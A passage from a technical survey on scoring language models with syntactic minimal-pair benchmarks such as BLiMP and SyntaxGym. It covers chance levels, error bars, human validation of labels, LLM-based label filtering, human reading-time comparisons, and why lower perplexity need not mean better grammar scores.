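In the last row, the item passes if the gap between the two highest values is larger than the gap between the two lowest. Chance is therefore between 6/24 (25%) and 8/24 (33%). If the random surprisals come from a symmetric distribution, items in the last row pass half the time and chance is 7/24, or 29%. Hu and colleagues put it "somewhere below 25%", again in both versions. They may have multiplied the probabilities of the first two comparisons as if the comparisons shared no value.

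The last row is also where a sensible model should fall. "Who was" and "forgotten" each make "found" easier to predict, and it is easiest to predict with both. Both imaginary models in the earlier garden-path table show this order, and only the third part of the criterion distinguishes them. If each cue helps a model, whether it meets the whole criterion depends only on the interaction, and it would pass by chance about half the time.

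*Winoground* (2022), a test of image captions, is a published parallel. Each item has two images and two captions, and each of the four image-caption pairs gets a score. The strictest measure requires the right caption to win for each image and the right image to win for each caption. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) correctly gives the chance level as 1/6, because both matching scores have to beat both mismatched ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders. If the four comparisons were independent, the chance level would be 1/16. An agreement item scored by both its rows and its columns would also have a chance level of 1/6.

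These chance levels assume a model that guesses independently each time. Models that are ignorant in other ways may score higher or lower. *WinoPron* (2024), a test of how systems interpret pronouns, requires the right answer with four sets of pronouns in the same sentence template, and gives chance as 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A system that ignored the pronoun and guessed once per template would pass 50%. On the agreement suites, a model that ignores the subject passes no items.

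### From pair accuracy to joint accuracy

Suppose a model chooses the right verb after 80% of singular subjects and after 80% of plural ones. Its pair accuracy is 80%, but its score under the joint criterion depends on whether the errors fall on the same items:

| Share of items | Errors on the same items | Errors independent | Errors on different items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs right | 80% | 64% | 60% |
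| One pair right | 0% | 32% | 40% |
| Neither pair right | 20% | 4% | 0% |

If the model passes the two pairs at rates p and q, the joint score is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q.

The two extremes point to the two problems described earlier. A model with a fixed preference for one verb form gets one pair right, while a model that makes the verb agree with the distractor gets neither right. A joint score of 60% would mean that the model chose the same form after both subjects in 40% of the items. A joint score of 80% would suggest that the verb agrees with the distractor in 20% of them. Unrelated errors would produce a score near 64%, but a mixture of both problems could too.

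If the model instead got every singular subject right and 60% of the plural ones, its pair accuracy would still be 80%, and its joint score would be exactly 60%. Distinguishing this case from the one in the last column requires the accuracy for each pair separately.

Winograd schemas are pairs of sentences in which changing one word, such as "heavy" to "weak", changes whom a pronoun refers to. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) found that requiring correct answers to both sentences in a pair lowered accuracy less for people than for language models. This suggests that people's correct answers more often come from understanding the contrast. However, the drop can never exceed the error rate on single sentences, so whoever makes fewer errors will tend to have a smaller drop anyway.

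Joint scoring reduces the credit for a shortcut that solves only some sentences in a group but, as *Back to Square One* (2021) points out, a shortcut that solves all of them still earns a perfect score. Agreeing with the first noun is such a shortcut in the agreement suites.

### How far luck can move a score

A model's probabilities for a fixed set of sentences don't vary from one run of the test to the next. The uncertainty comes from the choice of items, because the author could have written 24 others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. For pass-or-fail items, the standard error of a score s on n items is then

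SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 70%:

| Number of items | Example | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One construction in a small hand-written collection | 28 points |
| 24 | One suite of Hu and colleagues | 18 points |
| 100 | One paradigm of the Dutch BLiMP-NL | 9 points |
| 1,000 | One BLiMP paradigm | 3 points |

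*BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian collection, has about ten pairs per construction, which is enough to detect only very large differences on a single construction. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 320 items per construction.

This formula is unreliable for small suites. If a model passes all 24 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail an item. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that intervals based on this formula were too narrow. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code. For 17 passes out of 24, the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 85%, while the usual formula gives 53%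 to 89%. For 24 out of 24, the Wilson interval runs from 86% to 100%, so a model with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of one item in eight.

The score a model needs to show that it is doing better than guessing depends on both the chance level and sampling error. On a 24-item suite with a chance level of 25%, a guesser passes 11 or more items about 2% of the time, so a score of 46% is good evidence that the model is not guessing. With a chance level of 50%, a model would have to pass 17 items, or 71%, for comparable evidence.

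Testing more suites or models makes it more likely that at least one high score is due to chance. According to *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), a random classifier has about a 4% chance of scoring above 55% on the 273 Winograd sentences, but the chance that at least one of ten such classifiers does so is more than a third. By the same reasoning, a model that guesses at random on 34 suites of 24 items, each item with a chance level of 25%, has about an even chance of passing 11 or more items on at least one suite.

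Comparisons between two models can be more precise because both are tested on the same items. If the models score 70% and 80% on 24 items, the margin of error on the difference is 24 points when their results are treated as unrelated. Miller recommends computing the difference item by item instead. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the margin to 17 points, which is still too wide to establish a 10-point difference on one suite.

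### A thousand items from one template

The 3-point margin for a BLiMP paradigm assumes 1,000 independent pairs. Pairs generated from one template reuse the same words, and a model that mishandles a verb will tend to fail most of the pairs that contain it. When items come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of items is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

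A test might have 1,000 pairs built around 50 verbs, with 20 pairs for each. If the correlation between results for the same verb is 0.3, the 1,000 pairs carry as much information as about 150 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to 7. If the verb alone decided the result, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the margin would be nearly 13 points.

These correlations are invented, but Miller found the same problem in existing tests by calculating a standard error that allows for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage, it was only 10% larger. BLiMP may also have this problem because it repeats some words often. According to White and Arase, 20 words account for 14.3% of the nouns, verbs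 and adjectives they set out to vary in BLiMP, compared with 2.9% in their own version with common words.

Even the wider margin covers only variation from using other words in the same template. It can't be used to estimate how the score would change with a different template, because the paradigm has only one.

### Averaging suites

The SG score is the average accuracy over all the suites of Hu and colleagues, and their chance levels differ:

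| Suites | Number | Chance by counting | Chance in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre embedding | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Pseudo-clefts | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 6 | 25% | 25% |
| Fillers and gaps | 6 | 25% | 25% |
| Subordination | 4 | 25% | Not given |
| Garden paths | 6 | 25% to 33% | Below 25% |
| "Any" and "ever" | 4 | 20.8% | 15.6% |

The pseudo-cleft rule compares two sums, and by symmetry each is larger half the time, so chance is 50%. The study's formula for subordination prints the second inequality the wrong way round, which doesn't affect the chance level, but anyone copying the formula would need to correct it. Chance averages about 28% over these 33 suites, so the figure of about 25% that Hu and colleagues give for the whole collection is only slightly low.

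A score of 60% thus means less for pseudo-clefts than for agreement. One correction is to ask how far the model got from chance to a perfect score:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

This correction turns a score of 60% into 20% for pseudo-clefts and 47% for agreement. It also helps when comparing collections. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on sentences with their syntax trees written out as brackets. The model scored 81.4% on the suites and 81.0% on BLiMP, but after correction these scores are about 74% and 62%. The correction is rough because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. A model that always prefers the same verb form, for example, would get −33% on agreement.

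To compare types of network, Hu and colleagues subtract the average score of all the models on each suite from each model's score on that suite. This removes differences between suites in chance level and difficulty, but the result depends on which models are in the study and doesn't measure how good any of them is in absolute terms.

An SG score also depends on how the suites are weighted. *GiLT* (2026), which adds graphs of grammatical relations to a Transformer, averages the six groups of suites instead of the individual suites. A model that scores 30% on licensing and 90% on everything else would average 72% by suite but 80% by group, because licensing makes up 10 of the 33 suites but only one of the six groups. That difference is about as large as the 7.6-point improvement *GiLT* reports over its baseline. The comparison with the baseline is fair because both models were averaged in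 the same way, but SG scores from different studies may not be comparable. *GiLT* is also right to exclude a seventh group, which contains only one sentence, because passing or failing it would move a seven-group average by 14 points.

Averaging reduces sampling error. Thirty-four suites of 24 items make 816 items, and at a score of 80% the margin of error is a little under 3 points. Wang, Tu and colleagues report SG scores to two decimal places without a margin. Their table gives 69.80 for an ordinary model and 81.40 for the one trained on bracketed trees, a gap far too large to be due to chance in the choice of items. Two other designs score 78.62 and 78.68, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. The table gives error figures for two other tasks, but these measure how results vary when researchers repeat the last stage of training, not how they would vary with other test items.

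A margin of 3 points applies to new items for the same suites. The uncertainty about other grammatical phenomena is larger. If the suites were a random sample of English constructions and their scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin on their average would be about 8 points. White and Arase compute their intervals over the averages of the 67 paradigms for a similar reason. But nobody chose the suites or the paradigms at random, so even the wider interval can't cover untested phenomena.

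### What pass or fail leaves out

Reporting the margin, the difference in surprisal, shows how strongly a model prefers the right form, which pass-or-fail scoring does not record. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025) show how informative the margin can be in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*. They returned to the parasitic gaps that Lan and colleagues had tested and wrote 33 usable items with the help of a language model. One of the sentences was "The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely".

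On these items, GPT-2 scored 51.5% by direct preference and 87.9% by the difference in differences. Both criteria have a chance level of 50%, so the second isn't easier to pass by guessing. The margins help explain the gap. Direct preference favoured the right continuation by an average of 2.17 bits, but the reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 8 bits, so the particular words in an item mattered far more than the average preference. The difference in differences had a larger average margin (5.17 bits) and half the standard deviation, because subtracting the difference measured on the sentences with "that" removes much of the effect of the words.

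Lan and colleagues had reported 5.6% and 68.8% for the same model on their own sentences. The 95% Wilson interval for 87.9% of 33 items is 73% to 95%, so sampling error in the new items is unlikely to explain either increase. Pistotti and colleagues attribute the improvement to clearer sentences.

They recommend looking at each effect of the filler separately. Replacing "that" with "who" changed the surprisal of the critical words as follows:

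| Gaps in the sentence | Average change |
|---|---|
| Both | −2.61 bits |
| Only the later one | −3.50 bits |
| Only the one inside the subject | +1.32 bits |
| None | +4.22 bits |

All four changes were statistically significant, but the third was by far the weakest. Reporting only that all four passed would have hidden this difference. Averages also hide variation among items. If the individual changes were roughly normally distributed, the reported statistics imply that about a quarter of the items in the third row changed in the opposite direction.

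Accuracy and average margin can move in opposite directions. When White and Arase replaced common words with very rare ones, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell by 0.8 points while its average margin rose slightly. A few items with large margins can raise the average even as others fall below zero. Margins also depend on a model's overall confidence, so a larger margin in one model than in another doesn't necessarily mean better grammatical knowledge.

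For a joint criterion, the natural summary of an item is its smallest margin. *Back to Square One* defines its group score this way, giving each group the score of its worst member, whatever the scoring method. An item passes exactly when its smallest margin is above zero, so readers who have these margins can compute the pass rate and see how many items narrowly passed or failed, but they cannot recover the margins from a published percentage.

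## Checking labels and criteria against human speakers

Every score so far depends on the labels being right, meaning that speakers of the language prefer the sentence labeled good to the one labeled bad. A person checks the rule behind each template, but a script then produces a thousand pairs that nobody reads one by one. For example, BLiMP treats "boast" as a verb that takes no object, but Warstadt and colleagues point out exceptions such as "The spa boasts 10 pools", so whether a label is right can depend on which nouns the script draws. Acceptability is also a matter of degree, and speakers may hear little difference between two sentences even when a rule allows one and forbids the other.

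### How speakers judged BLiMP

Warstadt and colleagues checked a sample of five pairs per paradigm on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each pair, twenty native speakers in the United States chose one of the two sentences. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of the pairs, while individual judges chose it 88.6% of the time.

Carelessness can explain some of the cases where individual judges disagree with a label, but almost none of the cases where most judges do. If each judge independently chose the wrong sentence by mistake in 11.4% of pairs, at least half of 20 judges would choose wrongly in only about 2 pairs out of 100,000. When most judges reject a label, the sentences or the label are probably flawed.

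Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, call a label unsupported if no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence. Of the 348 pairs with published judgments, 19 (5.5%) have unsupported labels. This is more than the 3.6% implied by Warstadt and colleagues' figure, partly because ties count as unsupported and probably also because the file includes some pairs that were left out of BLiMP. The judges tied on "James is pleasant to flee from" and "\*James is apt to flee from". The grammatical rule is clear, but half of the judges preferred the second sentence, perhaps because fleeing from someone pleasant seems implausible.

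A model that always chose the sentence that most speakers prefer would therefore lose 4 or 5 points on BLiMP. Above about 95%, a higher score may only mean closer agreement with the labels.

BLiMP kept a paradigm if a majority of speakers agreed with the label on at least four of its five sampled pairs, and two paradigms failed. Five pairs are a weak test of a template that generates a thousand pairs. If speakers rejected a fifth of a template's labels, the template would still pass 74% of the time, and it would pass 34% of the time if they rejected two fifths.

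Individual judges had particular trouble with these paradigms:

| Example | People | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed/\*embarrassed Spain | 61% | 35% |
| Only those doctors who/\*Those doctors who only Karla respects ever conceal many snakes | 72% | 85% |
| What could Alan discover he/\*who has run around? | 73% | 77% |
| Mark imagines Erin might admire herself/\*himself | 75% | 73% |
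| Julia wasn't fun/\*unlikely to talk to | 75% | 72% |

GPT-2 scored 13 points higher than people on the sentences with "only". This gap is a reason to recheck the sentences before concluding that GPT-2 knows English better than people do, because a model can match a linguist's rule on sentences that ordinary speakers find confusing.

### Forced choices and ratings

Speakers have checked far more of the items in some newer collections. For *BLiMP-RO*, 260 Romanian speakers took part in five experiments, and at least 50 of them judged each hand-written item by choosing the more natural sentence. They chose the intended sentence in 96% of trials, and a majority chose it for 487 of the 488 items that contrast a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. Both figures exclude 20 of the original 528 items, which the researchers dropped either for flaws such as a second agreement error or because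 they had no consistent answer key.

Even when speakers nearly all choose the same sentence, a forced choice shows only that they prefer it, not that the other sentence is ungrammatical. *BLiMP-RO* also has 20 items in which both sentences are grammatical but one is more natural, such as a sentence with and without its subject pronoun. Speakers chose the intended sentence on these items 97.1% of the time, slightly more often than on the items with an error.

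The second stage of *BLiMP-RO* used 6,000 more pairs, written by Claude Opus 5.5, and a more informative question. For each pair, two or three people said whether only the intended sentence was correct, both were, or neither was. The researchers kept the 5,942 pairs on which the judges fully agreed.

For the Dutch collection BLiMP-NL, native speakers instead rated single sentences on a seven-point scale, and nobody saw both sentences of a pair. Ratings can show when both sentences in a pair sound fine or both sound terrible. But they are noisy, because people use the scale differently and no one compares the two sentences directly.

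Checking matters most when the labels come from an official standard. In *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) took sentences from a language-advice website run by a Quebec government agency and had twelve students judge every pair. On average, 86% of the judgments agreed with the majority, ranging from 96% for the verb endings "-é" and "-er", which sound alike, to 70% for sentences with a stranded preposition. This measures how far the students agreed with one another, not whether they agreed with the website. The students had also received feedback on practice pairs and advice about which phenomena to watch for, which may have moved their answers closer to the official norm.

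Even so, Tang and Qu found unsupported labels in 112 of 1,693 pairs (6.6%). One pair has the subject "La majorité des amis de Pierre" (most of Pierre's friends), and the judges split evenly between a plural and a singular verb, plausibly because people use both. Tang and Qu had already discarded 18 pairs whose two sentences were identical in the published file, an error that a one-line script would detect.

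### Language models as judges

Recruiting human judges takes time, especially for languages with few speakers, so benchmark builders may want to use a language model instead. Tang and Qu tested this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. Each model checked every pair in two ways, by choosing the better sentence and by rating each sentence on its own from 1 to 5. In the rating check, a pair counted as suspect unless the sentence intended to be better got the higher rating.

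To compare the models with people, Tang and Qu repeatedly set aside one, three or five human judges per pair and treated the majority of the remaining judges as the correct answer. These are the results for BLiMP:

| Who checks the pairs | Agreement with the majority | Unsupported labels caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 92% | 46% | 26% |
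| Five people | 93% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini, choosing | 95% | 9% | 36% |
| Claude, choosing | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-6, choosing | 94% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini, rating | 90% | 39% | 19% |
| Claude, rating | 83% | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-6, rating | 81% | 38% | 9% |

When the models chose between the sentences, they agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did, but they caught far fewer unsupported labels than one person did. Agreement is a poor measure here because most labels are right. A checker that approved every label would also agree with the majority about 94% or 95% of the time, without catching any unsupported labels.

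Rating single sentences caught more of the unsupported labels but raised many more false alarms. Tang and Qu combine the last two columns into their harmonic mean, F1. Gemini had the highest F1 of any model, 0.254, when rating single sentences. One person scored 0.239 and a panel of three scored 0.331. With only 19 unsupported labels, the interval for the difference between Gemini and the panel runs from −0.304 to +0.150, so the BLiMP results alone don't rule out that Gemini is as good as three people. On the larger Quebec French collection, the best model-based checker also scored between one person and a panel of three.

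The researchers also showed the models the intended label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. The models' answers could not replace a panel of human judges. The researchers write that this method never beat a single judge, although their table gives its best result on BLiMP as 0.244, just above one person's 0.239.

### Filtering out the hard pairs

If a model-based checker made random mistakes, a benchmark would mostly just lose some items. Tang and Qu suspected that the mistakes were biased, because the checkers resemble the models the benchmark is meant to test. They scored BLiMP and the Quebec French pairs with ten open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and looked only at pairs whose labels most human judges supported. They chose Gemini's ratings as their main filter before scoring any of the models.

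The ten models were on average 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the supported pairs that Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Quebec French supplied 341 of the 364 flagged pairs, so it almost entirely determines this figure. On BLiMP alone the gap was 15.7 points, with an interval of 2.7 to 28.9. All ten models were less accurate on the flagged pairs with each of the seven checkers (three models used in two ways, plus a vote among the three).

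One Quebec French pair describes a painter who uses oil, acrylic and watercolour. The intended sentence calls these "matériaux" (materials) rather than "médiums", and 92% of the human judges chose it. Only two of the ten models preferred it, and all seven checkers flagged the pair. Deleting the pair would remove an item that most people get right and most models get wrong.

Deleting every pair that Gemini flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of random pairs. In Quebec French, this filter removed 426 pairs, four fifths of which had labels that speakers supported. It also missed 27 of the 112 pairs with unsupported labels. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, and at most 2 of the 45 comparisons between models reversed. A filtered benchmark could therefore still show which model is better while exaggerating how close the models are to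 mastering the grammar.

People also tend to flag hard pairs, which complicates the comparison. When Tang and Qu filtered pairs using human judgments, the gap was 13.7 points for one judge and 21.7 for a panel of three. Gemini's ratings gave a gap of 19.5 points in the same analysis, statistically indistinguishable from the panel's, even though they flagged about three times as many pairs, which would normally shrink the gap. The checkers that chose between sentences provide clearer evidence of a bias specific to models. They flagged about as many pairs as the panel, but their gaps were between 27 and 33 points.

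Tang and Qu then repeated the study on 756 pairs from BLiMP-NL, fixing the filter, the ten models and the criteria for success in advance. The main result held in this third language. The supported pairs that Gemini flagged were 13.4 points harder, and filtering raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than deleting pairs at random. Other results were weaker. Filtering by Gemini and by people gave almost the same average accuracy, as on BLiMP, and most of the checkers were not clearly more biased than a single human rater.

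A likely cause is that the checkers and the tested models learned from similar text, so a sentence that one of them rates as unnatural is also improbable under the others. The study didn't test this explanation or include models above 9 billion parameters. Its advice doesn't depend on either point. Builders can use a model to find suspicious pairs but should have people check those pairs before deleting them.

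Human judgments are cheap, at least for English. Warstadt and colleagues paid 25 cents for every five judgments, so all 6,700 cost about $335 before fees. At that rate, 20 people could each judge 25 pairs for a total of $25.

### Reading sentences in a maze

Even when the labels are correct, people may not meet the criteria built on them. A four-sentence criterion predicts how a reader will respond at a particular word in several conditions, and asking people to choose the better of two complete sentences doesn't test that prediction. Wilcox and colleagues measured those responses directly in their 2021 reading study, using sixteen suites adapted from the collection of Hu and colleagues.

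They used a version of the Maze task. Participants read a sentence one word at a time. At each step, they see two words and press a key to choose the one that continues the sentence. A wrong choice ends the sentence. The time people take to choose the right word shows how hard that word is to process.

Usually the wrong option is a real word that doesn't fit. This fails if the test sentence contains an error. After "The lawyers next to the mayor", for example, neither "is" nor the other option would be correct. Wilcox and colleagues therefore paired each critical word with a made-up word and told participants to choose the English one. They did the same for about a quarter of the other words, so that made-up words wouldn't appear only at the critical points. They called this mixture the Interpolated Maze.

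Thirty people supplied reaction times for each item. Wilcox and colleagues averaged the times for each condition before checking which sentence people read faster. A suite's human consistency score is the share of comparisons in which people read the grammatical sentence faster, and chance is 50%.

People scored above chance on 13 of the 16 suites, although the article lists four exceptions rather than three: three of the four suites for reflexive pronouns, and agreement across an object relative clause ("The lawyers that the mayor hired are very organized"). People and models were about equally accurate overall and tended to do well on the same suites. The correlation between human and model accuracy across suites was 0.71 for GPT-2 and at least 0.65 for two of the other three models.

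Models and people differed on reflexives. The models had trouble only with "herself", but people also did worse with "himself" than with "themselves". This may be because the sentences with singular pronouns contained plural distractors, and distractors are known to interfere with reading.

None of this shows how often people meet a joint criterion, because Wilcox and colleagues scored both people and models on each inequality separately and averaged the results. The study's data are public, so someone could calculate the joint rates. Wilcox and colleagues also exclude interactions in their methods section, but they include one in their description of the garden-path suite and report that most items met it.

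A consistency score also depends on the number of readers. Suppose an error slows people by 50 milliseconds on every item, and the difference measured for a single reader has a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds. The average would show a slowdown on 57% of items with one reader, 82% with 30 and 97% with 120. People could therefore score 82% even though the error slows them on every item. A model's surprisals have no such measurement noise, so equal scores for people and a model don't imply equally reliable grammar.

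### How much an error slows readers

Effect sizes differed much more than accuracy scores. To compare bits with milliseconds, Wilcox and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts reaction time from surprisal, word length and word frequency. For GPT-2, each bit of surprisal added 12 milliseconds to the predicted reaction time, so an error that raised surprisal by 5 bits would give a predicted slowdown of 60 milliseconds.

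All four models predicted slowdowns that were too small, by an average of 95 milliseconds for GPT-2 and up to 126 for a large LSTM from Google. The Google model's figure is hard to interpret because its regression assigned only half a millisecond per bit of surprisal, so it predicted almost no slowdown whatever the surprisals were. GPT-2's predictions would have to be about four times as large to fall within the human confidence intervals in 90% of the tests.

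When Wilcox and colleagues fitted the regression only to words outside the critical regions, its average error at the critical words was 163 milliseconds in grammatical sentences and 244 in ungrammatical ones. They concluded that the models are less sensitive to grammatical errors than people are.

The numbers also fit another explanation, that people respond to an error with extra work that surprisal doesn't measure. Predicting slowdowns from surprisal assumes that each bit adds the same reading time everywhere. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes this as a test of the theory that surprisal fully explains reading difficulty. If the theory is right, a rate estimated from ordinary sentences should also work for garden-path sentences. According to *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026), surprisal drastically underpredicts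 those slowdowns too. That study investigates whether the rest of the slowdown comes from reanalysis, in which readers give up an interpretation they had already adopted.

A model's suite score would be the same under either explanation, because passing depends on the direction of a difference. But matching people's accuracy on a suite is weak evidence that a model processes sentences as people do.

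### When people miss a criterion

A low human score can come from a bad label, a criterion that is too strict, or the difficulty of reading under time pressure. Judgments without a time limit help distinguish these causes. In Marvin and Linzen's study, people chose the right verb across an object relative clause 85% of the time, so the poor Maze result on that construction probably reflects interference from the distractor, and the label can stay. If speakers had also rejected that verb when they had time to think, the author would need to rewrite or drop the items.

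How to interpret a model's score on such a suite depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants a model to write correct English can treat 100% as the goal, even if readers often miss the error. But if the model is meant to explain human reading, a perfect score on a suite that readers find hard shows that it doesn't match human behavior. In both cases, the model's score should be reported with the human score on the same items under the same scoring rule, because 60% is close to human performance if people score 65% but far below it if they score 95%.

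Sometimes the criterion itself is wrong. In one of the filler-gap suites, the criterion is that "my mother" should be harder to process after "I know who" than after "I know that", because "who" could be the subject of the next verb, as in "I know who sent the present". But "I know who my mother sent the present to" is also grammatical, as Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge. A reader who doesn't slow down at "my mother" has made no mistake, and neither has a model that assigns it a high probability. The comparison measures an expectation about where the gap will come, and a suite that includes it should report it separately from the comparisons that test a rule.

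## Why lower perplexity need not mean better test scores

Perplexity averages over every word of a text, so a model can learn or fail to learn a rule of grammar with almost no effect on its perplexity.

### What one rule is worth

Suppose one token in 100 depends on a contrast that a suite tests, such as "know" against "knows". A model that ignores the subject splits its probability evenly between the two forms. Once it has learned the rule, the right form gets 95% of that probability. The surprisal of the right form then falls by log₂(0.95/0.5), or 0.93 bits, but only at one token in 100, so average surprisal per token falls by 0.0093 bits. That multiplies perplexity by 2^(−0.0093), or 0.9936. A perplexity of 20 becomes 19.87, while accuracy on the suite could rise from chance to nearly 100%.

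Other improvements are worth much more. Say that 5% of the tokens are names that have already appeared in the same article, and that the model learns to give them a probability of 20% instead of 10%:

| What changes in a model with a perplexity of 20 | New perplexity |
|---|---|
| It learns the contrast | 19.87 |
| It gets better at repeating names | 19.32 |
| It gets better at repeating names but loses a contrast it had learned | 19.44 |

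By perplexity, the model in the last row has improved. On the suite, it has fallen to chance.

One token in 100 is also a generous estimate for most of the contrasts in these suites. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* found that 0.067% of the sentences in a child-oriented corpus directly show which noun a reflexive pronoun must refer to. At ten words per sentence, that is one informative pronoun in about 15,000 words. Learning the rule for those pronouns would lower perplexity from 20 to 19.999.

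Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) show in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* how much a score can change with very little text. They trained a small GPT-2 on 100 million tokens from the web and looked for BLiMP paradigms on which it did worse than chance. On one, which contrasts sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized" and "\*It's herself who criticized Karen", the model scored 37.2%. They then replaced 0.01% of the training text with synthetic documents containing about 30 examples of the construction and trained the model again. It scored 72.3%. So few examples could hardly affect the average loss over all the tokens, from which perplexity is calculated.

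The size of the gain is uncertain. A larger dose of synthetic text without the construction also raised the score, to 44.7%, and scores on some other paradigms changed erratically. On one paradigm, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 41.9%, fell to 31.0%, and then rose to 69.4% as the dose grew.

More ordinary text helped much less with this construction. Training the same architecture on 10 billion tokens instead of 100 million raised its BLiMP average from 74.8% to 80.1%, but its score on the "herself" sentences stayed at about 36%, even though the extra text must have lowered its perplexity considerably.

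### Five kinds of model on the same newspaper text

Hu and colleagues assembled their 34 test suites in large part to find out whether improving a model's perplexity also improves its knowledge of syntax. They trained four neural architectures and a 5-gram model on newspaper text, using samples of 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens, each contained in the next.

The neural architectures were an LSTM, an ordered-neurons LSTM, a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) and GPT-2, a Transformer, which can look back directly at any earlier word in its context. Only the RNNG learned from syntax trees, which an automatic parser supplied. These are the perplexities on a shared test text:

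| Model | 1 million tokens | 5 million | 14 million | 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.2 | 65.5 | 59.1 | 57.1 |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 71.8 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| RNNG | 122.5 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 | 529.9 | 183.1 | 37.0 | 32.1 |
| 5-gram | 240.2 | 158.6 | 125.6 | 106.1 |

The RNNG had worse perplexity than the LSTM on every sample but scored higher on the test suites, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two architectures' scores don't overlap. The LSTM scored lowest of all the neural architectures.

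The perplexity arithmetic makes this less surprising. On the largest sample, the RNNG's average surprisal was 0.29 bits per word higher than the LSTM's. That is about 30 times the reduction in surprisal that the imaginary model got from learning one contrast. An RNNG could therefore have learned many rules that the LSTM had not and still predicted the text less well.

To compare the effects of architecture and data, Hu and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a model's accuracy on each suite from its architecture and the logarithm of the size of its training data. Both had a significant effect. They then removed each predictor in turn and compared the two regressions by AIC, a measure of fit on which lower is better. AIC was −581 without data size and −574 without architecture, so removing architecture worsened the fit more. The result held when they excluded the 5-gram model and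 GPT-2.

This evidence covers these architectures over a 42-fold range of data, and a wider range could give it more weight. The regression doesn't include perplexity, so the case for a dissociation rests on comparing perplexity and test scores model by model, as with the RNNG and the LSTM.

Comparisons along a row of the table need care, because the vocabulary grows with the training text. Apart from GPT-2, the neural models replaced rare words with labels such as "unknown word ending in -ed". The smallest sample has about 24,000 known words and the largest about 170,000. A model trained on the largest sample must therefore predict many words exactly where a model trained on the smallest only has to predict a label, which raises its perplexity. This may be why the ordered-neurons LSTM appears to get worse after 5 million tokens. The RNNG and the LSTM are compared within a column, where both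 have the same vocabulary.

The GPT-2 that Hu and colleagues trained used the token list from OpenAI's original GPT-2, which had been trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. This list gave it outside information about which stems and endings English uses. When they trained GPT-2 on whole words instead, using the two larger samples, its perplexity was still good but its SG score dropped sharply. They call this result preliminary. If it holds, the way text is split can by itself make perplexity and SG score diverge within a single architecture.

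### Larger networks and more text

Larger networks and more training text usually improve perplexity. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) asked how much these changes improve grammar. They trained 125 LSTMs, using five layer sizes, five amounts of Wikipedia text from 2 to 80 million words, and five different samples of each amount. They tested the models on Marvin and Linzen's constructions, but substituted common verbs like "is" and "has" so that even the smallest training text would contain both forms of each verb.

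Increasing the training data from 2 to 10 million words helped on every construction. Of the three further doublings, up to 80 million words, only the one from 20 to 40 million had a measurable effect on average accuracy. Increasing layer size beyond 400 units brought no further benefit.

Accuracy varied widely between constructions. Networks trained on 10 million words or more were over 99% accurate when the verb came right after its subject. On reflexive pronouns across a relative clause, they scored between 61% and 76%, regardless of network size or the amount of training text. They also did poorly on sentences like "The authors laugh and have/\*has books", which have no distractor, and training on eight times as much text didn't help.

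Van Schijndel and colleagues estimated how much text would be enough by assuming that every doubling beyond 40 million words would remove the same percentage of the remaining errors as the doubling from 20 to 40 million. That doubling had reduced errors more than any other step after the first. If each doubling removes 10% of the errors, for example, halving them takes between six and seven doublings, or about 95 times as much text. By this method, the LSTMs would need more than 10 billion tokens to reach human accuracy on each construction where they were still worse than people, and trillions to reach 99.99% on most of them.

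The forecast applies to LSTMs, and a Transformer soon did better. GPT-2 XL, trained on roughly 8 billion words, scored 99% on agreement across an object relative clause in Newman and colleagues' test with hand-picked verbs. Van Schijndel and colleagues had found that two earlier Transformers, GPT and BERT, did no better than their LSTMs on seven of ten agreement constructions. But they used a different scoring method, and BERT had to choose the verb using only the words before it, although it was trained to use the words on both sides.

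### Transformers trained on syntax trees

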